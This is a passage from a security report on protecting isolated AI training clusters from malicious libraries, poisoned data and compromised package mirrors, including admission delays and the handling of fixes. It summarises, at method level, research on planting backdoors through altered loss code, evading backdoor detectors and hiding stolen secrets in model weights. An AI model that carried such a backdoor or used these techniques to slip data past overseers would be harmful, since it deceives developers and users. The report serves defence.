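To check an update for tampering, operators could train a small model twice from the same starting point, once with the old version of a library and once with the new one, and compare the results. But GPU runs can differ slightly even without tampering, so a subtle change might go unnoticed. The test would also miss a payload that activates only in large jobs.

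### How altered loss code plants a backdoor

A payload could also give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The model otherwise performs normally. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) was an early demonstration that changing the training code is enough to plant one.

They changed the code that computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so whoever controls this calculation can influence what the model learns. Their code worked in four steps:

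1. It computed the normal loss on a batch of training examples.
2. It copied some of the examples, added the trigger to the copies and gave them the attacker's labels.
3. It computed a second loss on the altered copies.
4. It returned a weighted sum of the two losses, which the rest of the training software used as usual.

In symbols, the returned value is

total loss = α₀ × normal loss + α₁ × backdoor loss.

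Choosing α₀ and α₁ is difficult. If α₁ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets noticeably worse at its real task. The right balance depends on the model and the data, which the attacker can't see, so the malicious code finds it during training. It computes the gradient of each loss separately, then chooses the nonnegative coefficients that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as small as possible.

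Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model. An air gap would therefore not stop the attack once the attacker's code was inside.

Tests of the method covered several tasks, including object recognition on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled images in 1,000 categories. In the table, the arrows show accuracy without and with the attack.

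| Normal task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Normal accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Pattern of nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects, starting from a trained model | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects, starting from a trained model | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
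| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify four particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge whether film reviews are positive | The name "Ed Wood" | Call the review positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

A developer who checked only the normal accuracy would have noticed nothing. The film-review backdoor is especially worrying because any review that mentions the director triggers it, so the attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger.

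The malicious code could also add a third loss that trained the model to evade backdoor detectors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this against three types of defence. The backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time, and normal accuracy fell by at most 0.9 percentage points.

A careful reader of the source code could have found the attack. But the automated tests in three popular machine-learning projects checked only the loss's dimensions, not its value. The attack also used extra time and memory, though this is hard to notice without a reliable baseline for the same job.

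Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph, the chain of mathematical operations from the model's input to the loss. An expert would inspect and sign a correct graph, and the software would compare it with the actual graph at every training step. The malicious loss requires extra operations, so the graphs would differ. This works only if the attacker cannot change the software that makes the comparison.

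### Backdoors from one poisoned image

Rahaman and colleagues combined a malicious extension with malicious data. An accomplice adds one image to a public dataset. The image has a trigger, a wrong label and a marker too faint for people to see. When the extension recognises the marker during training, it removes the marker, shows the model the image again in later batches, and multiplies the image's effect on the weights by five.

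With a single poisoned image, the backdoor worked 92% to 98% of the time across three image datasets, compared with at most 3.2% without the extension. Two filters for poisoned data missed the single image, though they caught most poisoned images when these made up 2.5% of the dataset.

At an isolated site that checks code and data separately, the code reviewers would find no trigger in the extension, and the data reviewers would have to spot one odd image among thousands. The experiment shows one way that attacks on software and training data could reinforce each other, a risk Thiergart and colleagues warn about in their draft standard.

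The attack also exposes a weakness in the graph check. Programs like ONNX Runtime rewrite the graph to make it run faster, and the result depends on the software version, the settings and the chip. Rahaman and colleagues point out that there is no public record of what the rewritten graph should look like. An operator could make one locally, but would first need a known clean copy of the software.

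How much an extension can do depends on the program it extends. ONNX Runtime's training mode exposes gradients and weights widely, PyTorch gives access through specific hooks, and a plugin for NVIDIA's TensorRT can read only the inputs it declares. Five malware scanners did not flag the malicious extension, because their public rules do not cover this kind of attack.

Other attacks do not change the model's weights. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) targets the random-number generator that image-generating models use, which makes the attack harder to find by inspecting the model.

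### Secrets hidden in the finished model

An air gap blocks network connections, but the developer may still release the model or let customers use it. Malicious code can hide data in the model during training, so that the data leaves the cluster when the developer moves the model out.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. They assumed that the victim fine-tunes (further trains) a downloaded model on private data inside an air-gapped network, and that the attacker can later only send ordinary queries to the fine-tuned model.

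The malicious code came with the model itself. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, included Python files that have to run when the model loads. A site that applies policies A to D only to software packages could therefore let this code in without checking it, as it could have let in Stuxnet's infected project files.

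During fine-tuning, the code looked for text that resembled passwords, access keys or personal identifiers. It trained the model to reveal each secret in response to its own numbered query. It also added a check code to each answer so the attacker could tell real secrets from ones the model had made up.

The researchers planted artificial secrets in the data for three tasks. With a model of about 3 billion weights, they recovered 98% to 100% of the secrets exactly, and the model's performance on its normal tasks fell by less than 3%. The attack also worked on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Because a model can memorise only a limited amount, the success rate fell to 67% for the smaller model and 85% for an 8-billion-weight model when the secrets' share of the training text rose from 0.37% to 0.68%.

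The malicious code changed the gradients without adding its own loss to the reported figure, so the loss curve in the training log looked much like that of a normal run. Training took about 14% longer, which an operator with a good baseline might notice. Four code scanners gave no alerts, and two AI models missed the theft in all 30 of their combined audits.

One defence, differentially private training, reduced the attack's success rate to zero by limiting the influence of each example and adding noise. It also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues warn that malicious model code could switch it off. Removing passwords and keys from the training data is more dependable, because the model can't memorise data it wasn't trained on.

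In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) hid images directly in a model's weights. Their malicious training tool, GradLock, copies training images into some of the weights before training starts, then blocks changes to those weights. The rest of the model learns to work around them. Anyone who downloads the finished model and knows the method can extract the images.

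The researchers recovered 100 small images almost perfectly from each of several image-recognition models. The images were still recognisable after the researchers compressed the weights, and after they removed 30% of them, though with some loss of colour. In a user study, 93.3% of participants did not notice the malicious code. Comparing checkpoints should make GradLock easier to detect, since a large group of weights that never changes would look odd.

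Rahaman and colleagues hid much less data, but in a way that is harder to detect. Their extension recorded five training settings, such as the learning rate, which developers may spend weeks of computing time choosing. It stored the settings in 14 bits and spread each bit across 1,024 weights, changing about 14,000 weights by a tiny amount each. The researchers read the settings back without error in all 57 runs, which included a model with 7 billion weights. A second version trained the model to reveal the settings in its answers to nine harmless-looking questions.

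These experiments show that small secrets can get out inside a model that the developer chooses to share, but not that malware could smuggle out a large model's weights this way.

### How much a limit on outgoing data would help

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave a "weight enclave", their name for a group of machines with direct access to the most sensitive models, so that copying a model out would take too long to be practical even if malware went undetected. Their draft gives no specific limit, and they note that the method works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave.

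To make the theft of a 1-terabyte model take a full year, operators would have to limit outgoing data to about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or 32 kilobytes per second. At that rate, an SSH key would get out in a fraction of a second, and 100 images like those in the GradLock experiment would take about 40 seconds, at one byte per colour value. The limit therefore protects the weights well but does little to protect passwords and research secrets.

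The draft therefore also calls for monitoring to detect hidden data. It suggests processing results inside the enclave so that less has to leave, for example by combining results or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. This would leave less room for hidden messages, though a short final answer can still carry a few bits.

A rate limit also does not stop data hidden in a model that the developer deliberately releases. Under the draft, transfers too large for the limit leave on encrypted physical media, and any hidden data would go with them. This is less of a problem for the draft's main use case, a company whose best models mostly do research internally, because outsiders can't read data hidden in a model if neither the model nor its answers reach them. A company that trains a model in isolation and then sells access to it does not have this protection.

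Hidden data could also leave the cluster in logs, for example when an engineer sends a crash report to a chip supplier. None of these experiments tested logs, and the attacker would have to get hold of the report. Sending only the necessary fields, in a fixed format, would leave less room for hidden data than sending the whole file.

### What the operator's signature adds

The draft standard allows only tested, signed code in a weight enclave. It also bans interactive programming there and requires the AI chips themselves to check signatures before they run anything.

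Under these rules, a library that an intruder replaced on the internal package server could not run in the enclave without a valid signature, and neither could any extra program that a payload tried to install. The operator would also have an exact list of approved software, which would help find and block a release that later turned out to be malicious.

If the operator approves a library with an altered loss function, its signature will still be valid, as SolarWinds' signature on the SUNBURST backdoor was. Rahaman and colleagues point out that neither signing nor reproducible builds check what a package does to a model's weights.

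Catching the compromised code then depends entirely on the tests run before signing. A test for network connections or stolen files would have missed the altered loss code, which only did arithmetic on data it was supposed to handle.

The draft describes a related problem, that an attacker could combine individually approved operations to leak data. One of its suggested solutions is for a chip's built-in software to enforce an approved sequence of operations. Like the graph check, this might catch an altered loss function, but only if the approved sequence came from clean code. If the operator recorded the sequence with the malicious library installed, the chip would enforce a sequence that includes the altered loss function.

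### What the security proposals require of incoming software

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes the term "SL5" (Security Level 5) from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to its subtitle, the RAND report is concerned with the theft and misuse of advanced models. The draft also covers the integrity and availability of models and research, so its scope includes sabotage through a library.

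The draft's supply-chain section nevertheless deals mainly with hardware, covering counterfeit parts, physical inspection, tamper protection and supplier vetting. The main safeguard for incoming software is the staging area, where code must pass the same screening for malicious content as training data. The draft also recommends custom-building critical components whose supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and keeping their source code and build scripts. This comes close to policy D, but only for selected components. The draft sets no admission delay and does not require operators to rebuild ordinary open-source packages.

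Part of the reason is that this first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It describes many other controls as necessary, and more are planned for later versions. Rules for a package mirror could wait, since a company can change them much faster than it can redesign a chip.

Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft discusses software supply chains more directly but requires even less. Its examples of the threat include the torchtriton attack and a 2024 campaign in which the criminal group NullBulge poisoned code on GitHub and Hugging Face. But its introduction leaves the supply chain to a related project, and its chapter on solutions contains no measure specifically for outside packages. It mentions limits on incoming and outgoing data only as an option for some high-security sites.

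The NIST draft recommends "zero trust", in which a system checks the identity and permissions of every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. This could keep malware in one job from reaching other machines. It would help much less against a malicious training library, because the library runs with the job's permission to read the data and change the model.

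Guo and Tomlinson also want a person to approve each model before it goes into use. The usual accuracy figures would not be enough for that decision, since they barely changed in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments. A more useful review would also cover the exact versions of the libraries used to train the model and any security warnings issued about them since the run began.

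## The cases compared: which mirror policies would have stopped which attacks

The table below summarizes the results for the five attacks on packages and updates. "In" means the malicious file would have entered the isolated network. The last column assumes a strict air gap.

| Case | A. Copy everything | B. Approved versions, pinned hashes | C. Admission delay | D. Rebuild from source | Execution | Effect |
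|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | In | In | In | Out, but customers had no source code to build | Yes | No |
| torchtriton | In, if copied during the attack | In, if the approver accepted pip's choice | Out with 7 days, perhaps not with 3 | Out | Probably | No |
| xz-utils, from Debian testing | In | In | In, even with 21 days | In from the release archive, out from the repository | Yes, on x86-64 servers | Not from outside, but possible for an insider with the key |
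| ultralytics | Depends on timing | In only if approved within hours | Out with 1 day | Out if built from GitHub | Yes, once a program used it | No |
| LiteLLM | Depends on timing | In only if approved within hours | Out with 1 day | Out | Probably | No theft, though the March malware might have spread internally |

The missing network connection, not the mirror policy, accounts for every "No" in the last column.

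### Why the policies performed so differently

Policy D did best because the source code stayed clean in four of the five cases. The attackers added their code during the build, uploaded it with a stolen token, or published it under the real package's name on another index. Anyone who built the real project from its repository would have avoided the malware. Only Jia Tan put part of an attack into the repository, and a site could still have avoided the sshd backdoor by not using the release archive.

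How well Policy C's delay works depends on how quickly somebody exposes the malware. Exposure took less than two hours for LiteLLM 1.107.0 and 264 days for Orion. The ultralytics miner kept processors so busy that users complained the same night, while the makers of SUNBURST and the xz backdoor took great care to avoid effects that ordinary users would notice. A delay therefore works well against thieves who hit everyone at once, but badly against the patient, well-funded attackers that Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard addresses.

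Policy B would not have revealed any of these attacks. It helps mainly by giving new versions fewer opportunities to enter.

Four of the payloads had to send data out or fetch something, and the xz backdoor waited for an incoming login. None of the attackers was aiming at an isolated network, so the "No" entries reflect their aims more than the limits of what a malicious package can do.

### The chance that a copy includes a malicious version

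Suppose a mirror copies the current contents of a repository every T days, and a malicious version is available there for w days. If the copying schedule has nothing to do with the attack, the chance of catching that version is

min(1, w/T).

When w is shorter than T, at most one copy can fall inside the exposure window, and this happens a fraction w/T of the time. When w is at least as long as T, at least one copy always falls inside the window.

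PyPI offered ultralytics 8.3.41 for about 12.4 hours. A week has 168 hours, so a weekly copy would have had about a 7% chance (12.4/168) of including it. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases, along with the shortest delay, in whole days, that would have kept each version out.

| Malicious version | Available for | Daily copy | Weekly copy | Copy every 30 days | Shortest sufficient delay |
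|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 1.7 hours | 7% | 1% | Under 1% | 1 day |
| LiteLLM, March versions | 2.5 hours | 11% | 2% | Under 1% | 1 day |
| ultralytics 8.3.41 | 12.4 hours | 52% | 7% | 2% | 1 day |
| torchtriton | Up to 5 days | 100% | 71% | 17% | Up to 6 days |
| xz-utils in Debian testing | 24 days | 100% | 100% | 80% | 35 days from release |
| SolarWinds Orion | More than 2 months | 100% | 100% | 100% | 265 days |

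The March figure for LiteLLM comes from PyPI's incident report, which gives the time from upload to quarantine as 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI served the files and took them down, so its figure deserves more weight than the 40 minutes in LiteLLM's *security townhall updates*. Using PyPI's figure raises the chance that a daily mirror would have copied the files from 3% to 11%.

The torchtriton row is a worst case. If version 3.0.0 appeared only on 30 December, as one listing suggests, it was available for less than a day, and a weekly mirror would have copied it less than 14% of the time. For xz-utils, the result depends on which distribution the site mirrored. Kali Linux carried the backdoor for only about three days, so a weekly mirror of Kali had a 43% chance of copying it. The Orion case is slightly artificial because customers usually downloaded its updates by hand, but an administrator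 who took the newest release between late March and June 2020 would have received a tampered one.

The four malicious versions of ultralytics were available for about 22 hours in total, so a mirror updated once a week would have had a 22/168, or 13%, chance of copying one. A mirror updated daily at a fixed hour would have had about a 60% chance. This is lower than 22/24 because the attacks of 4 and 7 December covered many of the same hours of the night.

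The formula also applies to policy B if the approver always takes the newest version, with T as the time between approvals. An approver who updates ultralytics once a quarter has about a 0.6% chance of choosing 8.3.41.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The copy takes no time, and the mirror covers the package in question.
- The attacker does not know the schedule. One who knew that a site copied PyPI every Sunday night could upload on Sunday evening.
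- The source really stops offering the version when its owner withdraws it.

The last assumption often fails when the staging host downloads from a public mirror instead of the index, because some mirrors keep files that the index has deleted. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, found more than 4,500 malicious packages, in 7,200 versions, on major mirrors of PyPI. For a site that copies from such a mirror, w may be months or years, even if PyPI deleted the package quickly.

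### How long an admission delay has to be

An admission delay of D days keeps a malicious version out only if somebody exposes it, and the source withdraws it or the site's operators block it, before D days have passed. If the version is still available after that, the delay merely shortens the window in which a copy can catch it. The probability becomes

min(1, (w − D)/T) when w is greater than D, and zero otherwise.

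For ultralytics 8.3.41, a delay of a day or more would have left no days on which a mirror could copy the malicious package. A seven-day delay would also have left none for torchtriton, but a three-day delay would have left two days of the full five-day window, and a weekly copy would have had a 29% chance of falling on one of them. For xz-utils, a 21-day delay counted from the package's arrival in Debian testing would have left three days, or a 43% chance with weekly copying. Counted from the release itself, the same delay would have left 13 days, and a weekly mirror would certainly have copied the backdoor. For Orion, a 21-day delay would have left 243 days before anybody knew about the compromise.

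Operators can lose the benefit of a delay by downloading too early. If the staging host fetches a version the day it is released and stores it for a week, the stored copy will remain even if PyPI deletes the original in the meantime. The host has to check that the source still offers the same file just before the transfer.

Until July 2026, an attacker could add malware to a PyPI release that was years old, though PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known abuse. PyPI now rejects files added more than 14 days after a release, so a mirror with a 21-day delay admits only files that are at least seven days old, even if it mistakenly counts from the release date instead of each file's upload date.

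### The evidence for dependency cooldowns

Willison (2025) credits William Woodruff with the usual name for an admission delay, "dependency cooldown". Woodruff argues for the delay because an attacker may spend weeks or months preparing to compromise a project, but the public usually finds the malware within hours or days of its release.

Woodruff's ten attacks included xz-utils, ultralytics and several on JavaScript packages. A seven-day delay would have stopped eight of them. According to the passage quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), a 14-day delay would have stopped all but one. The exception must be xz-utils. Ten attacks is a small sample, as Woodruff noted.

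*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which somebody used stolen credentials to publish malware under an established package's name. The attacks produced 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day delay in mirroring new releases would have kept out 36 of them. A three-day delay would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day delay, because those 40 were all removed within 2.5 days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

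These figures make the delay look somewhat more effective than it is. The study excludes attacks that came through a project's own release workflow, so it counts only the last two ultralytics versions and does not cover cases like Orion. It also cannot include malware that nobody has found. The results are good evidence about thieves with stolen tokens but provide little evidence about a patient insider.

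Santos-Grueiro's wider count of npm malware notices also shows how small risks add up under policy A. It found 33 separate incidents between April 2023 and September 2026, or nearly ten a year. Suppose that ten attacks a year each leave one malicious version online for the median 3.1 hours. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − w/T)¹⁰,

which comes to about 17% a year for a mirror that copies all of npm weekly and 75% for one that copies it daily. Copying less often helps, but it is a poor replacement for a delay that would have excluded nearly all of them.

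### Setting a delay in pip and uv

Python's installers gained usable support for delaying new releases within a few months. According to *Package managers need to cool down*, uv has accepted rolling delays such as "1 week" since version 0.9.17, in December 2025. Pip 26.0 added a fixed cut-off date in January 2026, and pip 26.1 added rolling delays. Three days after releasing version 0.31 of a program called LLM, Willison (2026) used pip's option to request a version at least four days old, and pip installed 0.30.

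Both tools measure the delay from the upload time that PyPI lists for each file. An isolated site that wants engineers' installers to enforce the rule therefore needs an internal server that passes on the original upload times. If the server lists the day of the transfer instead, the installers will apply the delay a second time. Enforcing the rule once, on the staging host, is simpler. Gem.coop, a package server for the Ruby language, similarly offers an address where new packages appear only after 48 hours, so its users don't have to configure a delay themselves.

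The delay must also apply without exceptions. The JavaScript installer pnpm now applies a one-day delay by default, but Santos-Grueiro notes that this default allows a release less than a day old if no older one meets the request. A malicious package published under a new name could get in this way because it has no earlier versions.

A small configuration error can also disable a delay rule. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool. It found 135 early adopters of the tool's delay setting, and seven days was the most common choice. One other project had written "default" where Dependabot expected "default-days", so Dependabot ignored the line and did not delay the project's updates. A site can test its own rule by requesting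 a harmless package released that morning and checking that the request fails.

### What happens if everybody waits

The LiteLLM data gives some support to the free-rider objection that a delay works only because other people install first. In March, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Users who had noticed something wrong sent PyPI 13 reports, the first of them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

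If victims were the only source of warnings, a universal delay would achieve nothing. If everyone waited seven days, the first victims would appear on the eighth day, because nobody would have installed the update earlier and been able to warn them.

But scanners can detect some malicious packages without anyone being compromised first. Joe Desimone of the security company Elastic built a scanner that used a language model to examine new releases. After a weekend without a false alarm, it flagged a malicious version of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested another scanner on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. That scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms a day. A universal delay would give scanners like these more time to catch a malicious package before anybody installed it.

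An isolated site can also run a scanner itself. The same researchers adjusted theirs to raise more alarms and used it on 1,596 packages at a large software company. It produced only 1.24 false alarms a day, few enough for a security team to check by hand. A site that reports what it finds also adds to the warnings that others rely on.

Insanitybit makes a different objection, that Woodruff's sample comes from a world in which attackers expect fast updates. If delays become normal, attackers could write malware that stays inactive for longer than the usual delay. SUNBURST stayed inactive for about two weeks. Victims would not detect such malware during the delay, though a code scanner might. The objection is a good reason not to treat 40 out of 41 as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to use a delay now, because attackers who steal tokens often can't wait. The longer their malware sits on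 the index, the more chances the package's real owner has to notice a release that nobody on the project made.

### The cost of waiting for a fix: PHP in October 2026

A security fix takes longer to arrive than the admission delay, because once it is eligible it still has to wait for the next transfer. With a delay of D days and a transfer every T days, a fix arrives between D and D + T days after its release. A site with a seven-day delay and weekly transfers gets it after 7 to 14 days, or 10.5 days on average.

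PHP is a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws, together named PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. The flaws were more than a decade old. Researchers at the security firm Calif had worked out how to exploit them with some help from AI, according to this week in security's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026).

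Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the PHP fixes came out (InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Decoy servers run by another security company received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the release (OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). Security agencies told operators to install the fixes at once or take their systems offline (Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026).

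A seven-day delay would have held the fixes until 28 October, and a 21-day delay until 11 November. Either would have been reckless for a public web server, because an operator on 21 October could not have counted on avoiding the mass break-ins that were feared. The mass break-ins did not come, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit and partly because large hosting companies had received the fixes early. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the response had been an overreaction.

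The same delay would have been much less dangerous on an isolated network, where strangers cannot send requests to the server. A week after the release, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria advised people to fix internet-facing websites first, and rated other equipment containing PHP as low risk if no untrusted network could reach it. On a training cluster, that might be a storage device whose control page runs on PHP. Somebody already inside the network could still attack it, as could malware or an AI model running unreviewed code there. The staging host needs fixes much sooner because it connects to the internet, so it makes sense to give its own software a short delay or none, and to keep the longer delay for files bound for the isolated network.

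Operators can also vary the delay by source. *Package managers need to cool down* argues against adding a delay to Linux distributions because they already review and test packages before release, so delaying security fixes would do more harm than good. This argument is reasonable for security updates to a stable edition, but less convincing for a development branch such as Debian testing, where the xz backdoor got through the existing review.

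Many fixes are less urgent than PHP's because they come out before the public learns of the flaw. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, found that this was true of about 83% of the flaws it examined. In those cases, part of a site's update delay may have passed by the time attackers learn of the flaw. The details of PHP's flaw leaked before the fix, so a site that delayed the update would not have had this advantage.

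Even a quick fix may not fully repair a flaw. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported a further set of patches, one of which corrected an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. At a site with a 21-day delay, the October version would have become eligible about a week before the new patches came out, and the replacement would not have been eligible until December.

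### Exceptions for urgent fixes

Most tools allow exceptions to the delay. Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, ignore it by default when an update fixes a known security flaw. Hex, the installer for the Elixir language, lifts the delay only if the installed version has a published warning or its authors have withdrawn it. Pip and uv let a user set the delay to zero for a single command.

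An automatic exception for security fixes gives an attacker a way around the delay. Insanitybit points out that someone who controls a package could publish a malicious version and then report a security flaw, possibly a real one, in the previous version. Update tools would treat the malicious version as a security fix and install it without the waiting period meant to expose it. Real emergencies carry a similar risk, as when Ultralytics' supposed fix, version 8.3.42, also contained the malware.

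An exception to a package rule is safer if it names one exact version and its hash. Pnpm, for example, has an optional rule that refuses a release if earlier ones carried better evidence of where they came from. Santos-Grueiro describes how the rule blocked axios 0.30.3, a legitimate release. Users who responded by exempting the whole axios package would also have admitted 0.30.4, the attacker's release. Santos-Grueiro found 290 projects that exempt whole packages from the rule.

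Before making an exception, the operators of an isolated network can check whether anyone inside could exploit the flaw. If not, the fix can wait for the usual schedule. Otherwise, they can look for confirmation of the flaw from someone outside the project and read the changes between the old and new versions. Security fixes are often small, particularly when maintainers apply them to an older version without adding features, so a reviewer can realistically hope to understand every changed line. An unexplained new file or network address in such a release is a good reason to stop the update.

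Administrators may also be able to wait out the delay by turning off a vulnerable feature or blocking access to a server, neither of which requires new code.

### How a withdrawal reaches the mirror

An air-gapped mirror keeps serving a withdrawn version until the next transfer, or for longer if the mirroring software doesn't delete files.

After a short attack ends, a mirror that caught the malicious version keeps it for almost a full interval between copies. A weekly mirror that caught ultralytics 8.3.41 must have copied it during the 12.4 hours before its withdrawal, so the next copy would have come at least six and a half days after the withdrawal. The site would have offered its engineers the malicious version for a full week, fourteen times as long as PyPI did.

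The average exposure is therefore the same however often the site copies. A weekly mirror has a 7.4% chance of catching 8.3.41 and then serves it for seven days, for an average exposure of 12.4 hours. Infrequent copying makes infection less likely but gives it more time to spread through the site. An admission delay reduces both the chance and the average exposure to zero if the compromise is discovered before the delay ends. These figures assume that the next copy removes the file. Otherwise, a mirror that caught the version serves it indefinitely.

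The simplest improvement is to send warnings on a faster schedule than software. A warning can be a short text file with only the package's name, the version, the hashes of its files and a description of what the malware does. Because it contains no code to run, a site that transfers packages weekly could bring in warnings every day through a one-way diode, with no admission delay. That would have cut the wait for the warning about 8.3.41 from about a week to a day at most. It would have made almost no difference for Orion, because the warning came so late.

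Operators should be careful about letting the warnings delete files automatically. A false warning could remove a security fix or a library that a training run depends on, and investigators may need the original file. The internal server can instead stop offering the file until someone has checked the warning. It should match files by hash as well as by version, since a version number can also match a clean replacement, as with xz-utils.

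Blocking the file on the server does not remove it from machines that have already installed it. Copies may also remain in container images and in installers' local caches, where a later installation can use them without contacting the server. The server's download logs show which machines requested the file, and a search for its hash can find stored copies.

If a lock file names the withdrawn version, every job that uses the file will fail once the server blocks that version. An engineer might then copy the package from a colleague's machine to get the job running again. Administrators can avoid this by issuing a corrected lock file at the same time as the block, usually one that pins the previous clean version already on the mirror.
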